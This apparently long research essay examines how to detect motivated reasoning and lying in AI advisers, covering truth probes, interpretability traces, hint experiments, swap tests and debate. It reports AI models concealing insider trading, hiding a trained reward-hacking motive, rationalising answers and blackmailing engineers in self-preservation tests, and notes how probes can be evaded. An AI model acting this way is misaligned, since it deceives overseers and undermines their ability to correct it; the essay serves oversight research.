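### What might remain inside the model

If the right answer is no and the system had everything it needed to work this out, what researchers could find depends on what happened to the true belief.

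A lying system represents "no" as the right answer and uses this knowledge to avoid giving itself away. Its answer should also depend on what its listeners already know. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this with two open models playing a trading system that had traded on a secret tip. A manager asked whether the system had received non-public information, and Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured "no" before it answered. With no money at stake, when the manager didn't already know about the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in one model and 13 in the other. The effect depended heavily on wording, and almost vanished in one model when the question was phrased negatively. Still, a sincerely mistaken adviser would have no reason to change its answer according to what its listeners knew.

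A true belief could also survive without guiding the answer. Bottman and Oblomkov's logic-puzzle model came close to this, since a probe could recover the right answer after rewards had taught it to give the wrong one. Whether the surviving representation still counts as a belief depends on what else it affects. If the retraining system relied on "no" when drafting policies but said "yes" when asked directly, its answer would contradict something it believed. If the representation no longer affected anything, it would be more like stored information than a belief. A detector trained on deliberate lies might miss both cases, because the system isn't using the truth to plan a deception.

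Training could instead have overwritten the belief, in which case interpretability would find no hidden "no". Developers can save copies of a model during training, so researchers could check whether an earlier copy believed something different. But training is largely meant to change what a model believes, and a changed belief may be an improvement. There may also be no earlier belief to recover. The pretrained version of Claude Opus 5 gave scattered answers about its own training, and most of the model's views settled only later.

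Finally, the system may never have formed the true belief, because it didn't look for the evidence. Mele's historian, who consults only the commentators she expects to agree with her, has no suppressed knowledge of the passages she missed. If an AI adviser searches for articles, its search history may show that it searched only for evidence on one side. If it reasons from memory, researchers might find that it briefly represented a consideration, such as the need for human oversight, and then dropped it. But a fair reasoner also drops considerations it judges irrelevant, so the omission alone wouldn't reveal a motive.

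| What happened to the true belief | Could a lie detector catch it? | What else researchers could look for |
|---|---|---|
| The system holds it and lies | Yes, if the detector is good enough | Sensitivity to what the listener knows |
| It survives but doesn't guide the answer | Perhaps | The surviving representation |
| Training overwrote it | No | An earlier copy of the model, or the cause of the change |
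| The system never formed it | No | Gaps in the search for evidence |

Pinker would expect a self-deceived system always to contain an accurate representation, whereas Mele wouldn't.

Lie detectors are hard to test even on lies. Shkolnikov cites Cooney, Africa and Irving's argument that a proper test needs models that researchers can show to have information contradicting what the models say. When the information is a fact, researchers can put it in the prompt. It is much harder to show that a model's private view on the ethics of retraining differs from the one it states.

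### Knowledge that a model doesn't report

Getting a model to report what it represents as true is called eliciting latent knowledge, after a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. They imagine an AI system guarding a diamond while people watch through a camera. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the people see nothing wrong, but the system may represent the diamond as gone.

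Suppose engineers train a "reporter", a program that answers questions using the system's activations. They can score it only on questions whose answers they know. A reporter that states what the system knows would do well, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the camera footage would conclude. The two give different answers only when people are fooled or don't know the answer, and in those cases the engineers can't tell which reporter to reward.

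On moral questions, the engineers might train the reporter using easy cases that nearly everyone agrees on. A reporter that had learned to predict the raters' opinions would pass every test. When the staff asked it about retraining, it would again give the raters' likely opinion, which could be the same opinion that had slanted the system. The staff would then seem to have independent confirmation of the system's answer.

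One partial solution is to fit the probe before the motive can affect it. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted theirs before they began rewarding bluffs, so the probe couldn't have learned to favour the rewarded answer. This works only if the model still represents truth in much the same way after training, but Du and colleagues found that ordinary post-training changed the direction separating true from false statements very little. The probe still couldn't recover a belief that training had overwritten.

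AI systems may help with this research, but it is harder for them than some other safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could measure their progress on public benchmarks. Yueh-Han and colleagues contrast this with eliciting latent knowledge, which they describe as hard to supervise.

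Shkolnikov shows that questioning a model later can mislead, even when nothing depends on the answer. Two models were given ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the model was in the same state each time, and no run could contain a secret choice of its own. Yet when Shkolnikov later asked the models what they had chosen, their answers varied across the ten options.

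The models could stick to a secret choice when the prompt gave them one. When it said the choice was number 8, they gave that answer a probability of about 99.9%. They were almost as consistent after naming a choice in the conversation, and if asked for their reasons, they rationalised that choice.

The same problem would arise if someone asked the agents in *Trilemma*, after the work was allocated, whether Alice was well suited to the task. Their answers would show what they favoured when asked, which may not be what they believed when they made the claim. But an arbitrary choice between ten options is an extreme case. If a model gives the same view in many separate conversations, that view probably comes from its training and existed before the question was asked. Researchers can also avoid the problem by recording the model's activations while it makes the original claim, provided they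 can tell from the activations what it believes.

### Whether truth probes find beliefs

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann doubt that current interpretability methods can detect the distortion. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), they tested two well-known kinds of probe. One was trained on statements labelled true or false. The other was trained without labels to find a feature of the model's activations that took opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth does. Both failed to generalise in basic ways. For example, probes trained on ordinary statements could do badly on the same statements with a "not" added.

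Levinstein and Herrmann also object more generally that in any list of labelled statements, the true ones probably have other things in common, such as being widely believed or sounding like a textbook. A probe that tracks one of these properties can score well without measuring what the model believes. They criticise several arguments that language models have no beliefs, and treat the question as one for experiments to settle.

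Later work has largely answered the objection about negation. In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler traced the failures to a second direction in the activations, which depends on whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Probes that allowed for this direction worked on both kinds of statement. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that probes trained on simple statements also worked on more complex ones and on answers to questions.

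It also matters whether the model uses what the probe measures. Shkolnikov cites work by Mendozza and Søgaard in which altering truth-related activations changed the models' behavior. That is better evidence of belief than an accurate probe alone, since a model could contain information it never uses. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation should count as a belief to the extent that it is accurate, coherent, used by the model and uniform across topics.

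These replies make truth probes more credible for plain facts, but the more general objection, that a probe may track popular opinion instead of truth, is still serious for philosophy. To tell the two kinds of probe apart, researchers need statements that are true but unpopular, or popular but false. They can find these in history or medicine, but in ethics people disagree about which popular views are false. If researchers label the statements according to their own opinions, the probe may learn those opinions.

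A probe would produce a score for "AI systems should have a say in their own retraining", but the score might measure what the system believes, what its raters would approve of or how familiar the sentence is. Researchers would have to check the score against the system's behaviour, as Sturgeon and colleagues did in their role-play experiments. For instance, if the system believed the claim, it should also rely on it when drafting a policy for another company. Even then, the researchers would have found what the system believes, but not whether a motive had distorted that belief.

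### Tracing where an answer came from

Researchers could look for the cause of the system's stated belief rather than for a hidden true one. If its answer about retraining depends on whether it has a stake, the answer is suspect even if it is right. An auditor could establish that dependence without settling the philosophical question, which is a big advantage over looking for the truth inside the model.

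In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did something like this for a maths problem. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a stand-in for the model built from 30 million "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they could partly trace how features influenced one another and the output. They then suppressed some features in the real model to check whether its answer changed as expected.

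In one prompt, a user asked for a calculation that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. The trace showed that it divided the user's 4 by 5 and gave the result, 0.8, as the cosine, which is actually about 0.76. It then multiplied 0.8 by 5 to get the user's answer. A reader would see a calculation leading to 4, although the model had started from 4 and invented the value of the cosine to fit.

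When the model couldn't do the calculation, it worked backwards from the user's suggested answer. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to match. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, it calculated the root and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

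This is strong evidence that interpretability can sometimes detect rationalisation as it happens. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the suggestion led to the answer, but their method couldn't show why the model used the suggestion. It takes as given the model's attention patterns, which determine what information the model carries forward from earlier text. The researchers also had a good idea of what they would find, and they report that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

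Dividing 4 by 5 makes sense only if the model is working backwards, so this step reveals the distortion. A slanted argument about ethics would be harder to recognise, because a system that weighs considerations unfairly may take no such step. Researchers would have to show that the weight it gave to each consideration depended on something irrelevant.

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for a motive that Samuel Marks and others had deliberately trained into a model. They had trained the model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's outputs during training, by exploiting biases that these programs supposedly had. For example, the programs supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate and to poems that ended with an extra verse about the poem itself. Training had also taught the model not to reveal what it was doing.

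Lindsey and colleagues found that one feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried with the assistant, whatever the subject. When they presented the same text without the conversation format, it was active in only one. The motive seemed to have become part of the assistant's character. When they suppressed this and related features, the chance of the extra verse in a poem fell from about 48% to 12%, so the features affected behaviour.

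This result is encouraging because training left a motive that researchers could find and partly switch off. But they knew what to look for, since the model had been trained on documents describing the biases. A system that learned a bias from its raters' preferences might never have been trained on a description of it, and might have no feature that researchers would recognise as "please the raters".

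When the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup, the features for the biases played only a small part. The recommendation came mostly from a habit that training had attached to recipes in general. The motive still mattered a little, because suppressing those features changed the answer to "vegetables". If a model had learned to favour consulting AI systems in the same way, researchers might find little more than a habit of being persuaded by certain arguments.

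### The same question with and without a hint

Researchers can measure how a cue biases a model by asking the same question with and without it. In early experiments of this kind, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023) showed models example questions arranged so that the right answer was always A. This influenced the models' answers to new questions, but their explanations didn't mention it. Later experimenters have looked for the same effect inside the model. In 2025, *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* reported that, in one small model, probes could identify which answer a hint had favoured, even after the model had finished reasoning.

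Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, extended this to three small open models: Qwen 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The questions were multiple choice and came from four sets, covering general academic knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again with a hint towards each of the options in turn. There were three kinds of hint:

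- a remark that an expert had indicated the answer
- an earlier reply, written as if by the model itself, that gave the answer
- a tag in the question's formatting that marked an option as correct

Mirtaheri and Belkin then labelled each response by comparing it with the model's answer to the plain question. The table shows the labels when the hint favours B.

| Label | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
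|---|---|---|
| Motivated | Anything but B | B |
| Resistant | Anything but B | The same as before |
| Aligned | B | B |

The earlier reply produced the largest share of motivated answers, and the formatting tag the smallest. Models resisted hints most often in algebra and least often on common-sense questions, which leave more room for interpretation. The smallest model, Gemma, gave motivated answers most often.

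Mirtaheri and Belkin tested whether motivated answers could be detected from activations when the visible reasoning didn't reveal them. For the expert and formatting hints, they therefore excluded responses whose reasoning contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They trained probes on some questions and tested them on others. Their probes, which can detect more complicated patterns than the weighted sum a linear probe computes, usually did better than linear probes, although linear probes did better on Llama once it had finished reasoning.

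Mirtaheri and Belkin used some probes to predict, before the model had written any reasoning, whether its answer would be motivated. They measured the probes' success by the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen motivated response a higher score than a randomly chosen response that isn't motivated. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect probe 100%. The probes scored from 65% to 82%, so they were useful but made many mistakes.

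Motivated answers are partly predictable this early, which suggests that the model has sometimes settled on an answer before it starts writing. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) likewise reports evidence that models often determine their answers in advance. This isn't a fault in itself, since someone who knows the capital of France can also answer before explaining how they know.

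Once the model has answered, anyone can see whether it resisted the hint. Motivated and aligned answers are harder to tell apart because both match the hint. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning distinguished them better than GPT-5-nano, a small model that read the question, hint, reasoning and answer. The probes' lead was clear for Qwen and Gemma but narrow for Llama. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the full text.

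In one case, Qwen answered a science question with A, then switched to B when the formatting tag marked B as correct. Its stated reasoning supported B without mentioning the tag. GPT-5-nano classified the answer as unaffected by the tag, but the probe scored the response 0.954 for motivated reasoning.

The results show that activations contain information about bias that a small model reading the text failed to find. They are weaker evidence that the text lacks this information. The probes were trained on many labelled examples of the same model responding to the same kind of hint, while GPT-5-nano had only written instructions. A more capable model, or one with similar training, might have done better.

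Another set of probes predicted which option the hint had favoured. At the end of the reasoning, they were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, even though the text hadn't mentioned the hint. They did worse on Llama but still well above chance. They often succeeded when the model hadn't followed the hint, so finding the hint in the activations doesn't prove that it determined the answer.

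In one setting, Mirtaheri and Belkin tracked this signal while Qwen reasoned about academic questions that came with an expert's hint. At one layer, the probe's accuracy was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and 0.95 near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. An auditor who checked only the middle of the reasoning could wrongly conclude that the model had set the hint aside.

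These answers may not all be "motivated", however. An expert's opinion is evidence, and following it is often sensible, especially on a hard question. The model's fault in that case is presenting the answer as the result of its own reasoning. The hint based on the model's own earlier reply is more like a motive, because an unexplained answer of its own gives the model little new information. This hint also changed the most answers.

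The probes may also be detecting something simpler than motivated reasoning. Motivated answers differ from aligned ones in whether the model would have chosen the hinted option without the hint, so a probe could separate them by detecting that the model represents the option as implausible. Such a probe would be useful only while the model still holds a true belief that training hasn't overwritten. Mirtaheri and Belkin don't know which features their probes rely on or whether those features cause the motivated answers. They also note that models may process correct hints differently from misleading ones.

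### When the motive is always there

The labels in these experiments depend on an answer that the model gave without the motive. When the motive comes from a hint in the prompt, the experimenter can get that answer by deleting the hint. This doesn't work for a motive that training has built into the weights, because it is present every time the model answers.

Suppose training has slanted the retraining system towards yes. It says yes when an experimenter asks it the question plainly, and again when the experimenter adds that the system itself is about to be retrained. Mirtaheri and Belkin's scheme would label the second answer aligned because the added stake didn't change it, so even a probe that had learned the labels perfectly would not detect the slant.

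Researchers would need some other way to get an answer without the motive. In the model with the hidden goal, the motive was mostly inactive outside the conversation format, so they could try presenting the question as ordinary text to complete. But this wouldn't undo a change to the beliefs stored in the model's weights. The new format might also change the answer for other reasons, since a model that is no longer playing an assistant may imitate the text's apparent author.

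Researchers would do better to compare the system with a twin trained without the slanting rewards, and to label an answer as distorted if the twin disagreed. They would need several twins, because small random differences in training could also change the answer to a close question. They would also have to know which rewards to leave out. If they already suspected particular rewards, they could learn a lot by comparing the system's answers with the twins', without any probe.

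The main use of a probe would be to find slants nobody had suspected. Researchers could create some slants on purpose, train the probe to detect them, and hope it also detected accidental ones. Nobody knows whether this would work on ethical arguments. Mirtaheri and Belkin say researchers still need to test their findings beyond multiple-choice questions with explicit hints.

Even a probe that did transfer could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 5% of a system's answers are distorted, and that a probe catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are distorted and the probe flags 40 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 sound ones. The share of its alarms that are right is

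40 / (40 + 190) ≈ 17%

This probe is better than the ones that predicted motivated answers in advance. If its scores followed bell curves of equal width, its AUC would be about 88%. But sound answers greatly outnumber distorted ones, and the table shows how much this imbalance matters.

| Share of answers that are distorted | Share of alarms that are right | Share of unflagged answers that are distorted |
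|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |

An alarm that is right 17% of the time can still be useful. An answer that triggers it is more than three times as likely to be distorted as a typical one, so the staff could ask someone to look at it more closely. The alarm would be a poor reason to reject the answer, though. When the probe raises no alarm, the chance of distortion falls from 5% to 1.3%, which is reassuring if the figures are right.

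But those figures come from questions whose answers researchers could label. They can't count the false alarms on philosophical questions without knowing which answers are sound. The probe might flag 60% of philosophical answers just because they differ from its training data, or it might flag almost none. The staff would also have to guess how common distortion is. If the system has a stake in the question, they might reasonably guess much higher than 5%, and a flagged answer would then be more likely to be distorted.

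Researchers may do better by looking at many answers together, because a slant from training should affect a whole subject. They could ask the system 50 questions about the interests of AI systems and 50 similar ones about the interests of companies or animals. At the rates above, the probe would flag about ten answers in a fair set and about 40 in a fully slanted one. Chance would be unlikely to explain a difference that large, and any general tendency to flag philosophy would affect both sets. But the probe could still be reacting to the subject of AI, so the researchers would have to repeat the comparison on a twin without the slant.

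Developers could undermine a good probe for motivated reasoning by training the model against it. If they penalised the model whenever the probe flagged its reasoning, the model might learn to reason fairly, or it might learn to represent its bias in a way that the probe missed. They could reserve at least one probe for testing only.

### More reasoning out of sight

Looking inside models is becoming more important because, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

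Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its plans partly for this reason. For years its main aim was to understand models completely, by describing their parts and how they interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). This includes monitoring activations for bad intentions that the model doesn't write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

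The change is sensible, but it probably helps more with lies and sabotage than with sincere bias. Lindsey writes that investigations of bad behaviour often depend on working out what the model was thinking or which parts of its situation drove its decision. Those are also the right questions to ask about a biased adviser, but the investigations Lindsey describes began after something had plainly gone wrong, such as a model attacking real computer systems. When a model gives a polite, well-argued answer about retraining, nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

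## Tests and safeguards when the answer cannot be checked

Companies that take advice from an AI system can change what they tell it, who gains from its answer or which system they ask, and see whether the answer changes. They can do this without access to the system's activations, which most of them don't have. They also don't need to know the right answer, so they can run these tests on ethical questions as well as engineering ones.

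### Hiding the stakes

Human advisers gave less biased advice when they judged two investments before learning which one paid them. An experimenter can run a cleaner version of this test on an AI adviser, because identical copies can take part with no memory of each other. Suppose a company is choosing between two customer service products, one of which runs on the adviser's own model. One copy learns this before comparing the products. Another compares them under the labels A and B, commits to a ranking, and only then learns which is which. If the first copy prefers the product that runs on its own model more often across many such comparisons, learning the products' identities early affected its preference. The cause might be the adviser's stake in the product or something it knows about its own model's quality. As a safeguard, the company can also avoid ever telling the adviser which product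 is which.

Hiding the stake from an AI adviser removes a motive that comes from the prompt, but not one that training has instilled. The stake is also hard to hide when the question is about it. For example, staff who want to know whether AI systems should have a say in their own retraining have to mention AI systems, because asking about an unnamed group would be a different question.

One copy of the system could set general criteria, such as when people affected by a decision should have a say in it and how much it matters if nobody can verify their judgement, and another copy could apply them to retraining. If training attached the slant to the topic of AI, the general criteria might be free of it. But the second copy would still have to judge whether a decision "affects" an AI system in the relevant sense, and it could sincerely be too generous.

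### Swapping who benefits

A swap test keeps an argument fixed and changes whose interests its conclusion serves. For example, an AI company might argue that regulators should let it delay publishing safety results until it has fixed the problems they reveal. The adviser assesses the argument in two separate conversations. The company is the adviser's own developer in one and a rival in the other.

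Suppose researchers write 200 questions like this, and the adviser supports the proposal 62% of the time when its developer gains and 48% when a rival gains. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.48 × 0.52/200) ≈ 0.049

The gap of 14 percentage points is therefore about 2.8 standard errors. If the names made no difference, a gap this large would appear roughly once in 200 such tests. The true gap could plausibly be between 4 and 24 points.

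That calculation treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. Since every question appears in both versions, researchers can also count the answers that changed. A 14-point gap is a net change of 28 answers. If 34 answers changed in the developer's favour and 6 in the rival's, that net change would be about 4.4 standard errors from zero, which is much stronger evidence. Researchers would also know which 40 answers to read closely.

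A system may have good reason to trust its developer more than a rival, perhaps because the developer has kept similar promises before and the rival has broken them. To rule this out, researchers could invent both companies and tell the system, at random, that one of them built it. Lehr and colleagues did something similar when they assigned identities to models. But if training made the system loyal to the real company's name, that loyalty may not transfer to an invented one. It would be best to run both tests, since a difference in trust between invented companies is hard to justify, while testing with real companies is more likely to show what the system does in practice.

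A motivated system could still pass if it is too sympathetic to AI companies in general, because its support would rise equally in both versions and leave no gap. A small slant could also escape notice, because the researchers would need almost 1,600 questions in each version for a 5-point gap to stand out as clearly as the 14-point gap did.

The retraining question is especially hard to test by swapping who is affected. Replacing the AI systems with human employees changes the moral question, because employees have rights and feelings that AI systems may lack. Replacing the adviser with a rival's system keeps the question much the same, but shows only whether the adviser favours itself over other AI systems. Researchers could instead vary the stated consequences. One version would say that systems consulted elsewhere mostly kept their goals, and the other would say that consultation led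 to more thorough changes. Even then, an honest adviser might answer the two versions differently for reasons unrelated to its own interests.

### Asking differently trained systems

The staff could put the question to several AI systems. Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting AI systems on questions where different systems converge, since systems that were tracking the truth ought to agree. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they make mistakes independently.

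Suppose three systems each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 93% of the time.

Now suppose the three systems share a slant that makes them all give the same wrong answer on 20% of questions. On the rest, each is wrong one time in eight, independently of the others. Each system is still right 70% of the time overall. But all three now agree on a wrong answer about 20% of the time and on a right one about 54% of the time, so when they agree, they are right only about 73% of the time, barely more often than a single system.

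| | Each system alone | When all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 70% right | 93% right |
| A shared slant on a fifth of questions | 70% right | 73% right |

Real systems are probably closer to the second row. Developers train them on much of the same text, sometimes including text that other models wrote, and hire raters with similar tastes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. The enthusiasm for AI that Trabelsi and colleagues measured also appeared across models from different companies.

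Disagreement between systems is more useful than agreement, because at least one system must be wrong and the staff can ask why they disagree. Agreement is stronger evidence when the systems are likely to be biased in opposite directions. For example, one developer may find consultation expensive while another advertises how well it treats its models. If systems from both claim that AI systems should have a say, a shared commercial motive is a less likely explanation, though both may have learned that opinion from the same books.

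### Letting systems argue

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and judging their attempts to persuade us. If so, we would expect people to be lazy and one-sided when they argue for their own views but more demanding when they assess someone else's.

Mercier later tested this with Emmanuel Trouche and others in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers. They then assessed answers and arguments that supposedly came from other people, but one was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong.

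An opponent has a reason to look for flaws that the arguer would rather not find, although people don't judge other people's arguments impartially, as the experiment on capital punishment showed. *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed supervising AI systems by having two of them argue opposite sides of a question while a human judge decides which has the better case. Because someone else assigns the sides, the judge doesn't need to know what either system believes, which is an unusual advantage against self-deception.

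Debate has helped judges choose the right answer in some experiments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges picked the right one of two answers 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. The debaters could quote the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate again helped when only the debaters could see the relevant text. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

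Those models are now old, and newer ones may be better debaters and judges. But the retraining question is more like the tasks with mixed results. No hidden text settles it, so a debater can't win by quoting a decisive passage.

A debate can also fail to expose a bias that both systems share. If both overlook the same consideration, the judge never hears it. If training rewarded arguments for consulting AI systems, both debaters may be better at arguing for it than against it. The staff could have each system argue each side in turn. If "yes" wins whichever system defends it, either "yes" has the better case, or the systems or the judge are biased towards it.

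### Choosing methods by their record

Bentham's Bulldog thinks a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman is arguably the most promising way to get good philosophy from AI. Developers would train several highly capable systems to reason in different ways. For example, the systems might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions about particular cases versus general principles, or in whether they prefer simple theories or ones that fit every detail of the evidence. Developers would then test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and put the philosophical questions to those that did best.

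The plan treats good reasoning as a general skill. If preferring simple theories leads to better predictions in physics and economics, that is at least some reason to trust the preference elsewhere, and philosophers currently have no better way to settle how much simplicity should count. The essay acknowledges, though, that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about ethics. It suggests combining the views of several successful systems, so that the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the quirks of one method.

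This selection would not remove a motive that operates only on uncheckable questions. Suppose 90 of 100 candidate systems learned from the same raters to overstate the case for consulting AI systems. This slant never affects their forecasts or proofs, so they score as well as the others. If the developers keep the best ten, about nine of them will have the slant. Combining their views won't correct it, because about nine of the ten err in the same direction.

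The developers could improve the plan by including questions whose answers can be checked and should be affected by the suspected motive. They could ask how often an AI system's advice improved its own retraining or, as Trabelsi and colleagues did, how much jobs with "AI" in the title pay. A system that exaggerates AI's achievements would lose points on such questions. But they would not detect a system that gets all these facts right and still gives too much moral weight to AI systems' interests.

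If a certain balance between intuitions and principles does best, they could also train a new system to reason that way instead of keeping the winning one, and leave out any rewards they suspect of causing a slant. This works only if they have some idea which rewards those are.

### Training for fair reasoning

Developers might try to train systems that don't engage in motivated reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the character and values the company wants its models to have. It counts "refusing to deceive yourself" as part of honesty. It warns that Claude might talk itself into an unusual action through a series of plausible steps, and that imperfect training may have given Claude mistaken beliefs that it doesn't know about. It also asks Claude not to favor Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help people.

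According to one passage, if Claude finds itself concluding that it would be good to help one group gain outsized power, it should take this as a strong sign that someone has manipulated or compromised it. This rule is well suited to catching sincere errors, because Claude can apply it without finding the faulty step. A similar rule could require a system to distrust any argument whose conclusion would benefit AI systems. The system would then also discount sound arguments for such conclusions. That may be acceptable for dangerous actions, where a wrong "yes" is much worse than a wrong "no". But if the staff just want the truth about retraining, the rule would replace a bias toward AI systems with a bias against them.

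The constitution also covers retraining. In it, Anthropic promises to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it, and asks Claude not to influence its own training in unauthorised ways. Claude can therefore give its view but cannot block a decision. Claude Opus 5 took much the same view in interviews, where it asked to be consulted. Anthropic says that the constitution directly shapes how Claude behaves, so the model may have learned this view from the document. The view could still be right, but the model's agreement is weak evidence for it.

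Writing down a principle doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. Models rewarded for one preference have argued around written principles that opposed it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied which kinds of training carry over to new situations. They used fictional tests in which a model could protect itself or its goals by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers tried several kinds of training:

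- About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%.
- When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much text, it fell to about 1%.
- Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well with a twenty-eighth as much text, although they looked much less like the tests.

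The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test can lower the measured rate without making the model behave much better elsewhere, which makes problems harder for developers to detect. The warning applies equally to swap tests. If a developer trains a system on pairs of questions until the gap disappears, the system might learn only to recognise such pairs and answer them consistently. Auditors should therefore keep some tests that the developer never uses for training.

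The success of the advice examples suggests an experiment in which developers train a model to help people notice when they are reasoning towards what they want, then test whether the model becomes fairer about its own interests. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test this, and it may be harder than preventing blackmail. Much of the improvement from the advice examples came from having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Claude could do this because it could recognise better advice when asked to. But a model that is biased about AI systems' interests might make an essay on retraining more biased when asked to improve it.

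The trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. A model could likewise learn what a fair-minded adviser would say about its biases without becoming fair-minded itself.

Carlsmith recommends training on examples of excellent human philosophy, especially cases where someone has to extend a principle to a new situation they actually face. These cases would be closer to an adviser's work than academic papers are. People in real situations usually have something at stake and may rationalise, so developers would need to check that models don't learn to do the same from these examples.

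It would be simpler to stop rewarding particular conclusions on contested questions. In the plan where AI systems grade their successors at philosophy, Bentham's Bulldog wants graders to judge the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agree with it. But graders who like a conclusion will probably also find the arguments for it more convincing. Developers can correct for this by subtracting each side's average score from the scores of its essays. Suppose raters give essays that answer "yes" on retraining an average of 7 out of 10, and essays that answer "no" an average of 6. Training on these scores pushes the model towards "yes". After the subtraction, a "yes" essay that scored 8 and a "no" essay that scored 7 both get a reward of 1, and each side's average reward is zero. According to Bottman and Oblomkov's formula, this removes the push towards either verdict, and the model still learns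 to argue well.

The correction discards useful information if the "yes" essays were better because "yes" is the right answer. It also leaves in place any slant from pretraining or from training on the model's manner. And someone has to decide which questions are contested, since developers presumably do want to reward a model for concluding that torturing people for fun is wrong. Even so, the correction seems worth making because it requires few resources and, unlike the tests, doesn't require anyone to detect the slant after it has formed.

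### Weighing the advice as an argument

A person can take advice as testimony, believing it because the adviser said it, or as an argument, believing it only as far as the reasons are convincing. Anthropic notes that people can sensibly rely on a doctor or an encyclopedia without checking, provided that their trust responds to how reliable the source is. The staff have little evidence that the system is reliable on the retraining question, so they should take its answer as an argument. They can then use a good argument even if the system is biased, just as a court can use one from a lawyer paid to argue one side.

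Staff who weigh an adviser's arguments for themselves are less protected than they might seem, because a motivated adviser presents the considerations it found convincing, and the staff can't weigh one it never mentions. Courts deal with this problem by also hearing the opposing lawyer. If the adviser argued for consulting AI systems, the staff can start a new conversation and ask for the strongest case against it, ask a system from another developer what both cases left out, and consult people who disagree. They can also ask which premises the conclusion depends on most, and spend their time on those.

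Staff can also use the timing design themselves. If the argument rests on twenty considerations, they could rate the strength of each one before reading the system's verdict or ratings. If their total differs greatly from the system's, the difference is worth investigating, but the staff may have motives too. For example, a company that would find consultation expensive has a reason to rate the objections highly.

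All this requires an argument that people can follow. If the system's case runs to 400 pages, or depends on concepts that nobody at the company understands, the staff are back to relying on the system's testimony for most of the steps. Spot checks help only a little. If one step in 400 is bad, someone who checks 20 at random has a 5% chance of finding it, and a steady slant across the steps is even harder to find.

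The system could write a shorter version, but it would then choose what to leave out, and a motive could bias that choice too. Or the staff could act only on arguments they can follow. They would then lose any of the system's discoveries that can't be put simply, and this loss will grow if AI systems become much better at philosophy than people. Carlsmith expects that some questions, such as what counts as manipulation in an extremely complicated interaction, may be beyond human understanding altogether.

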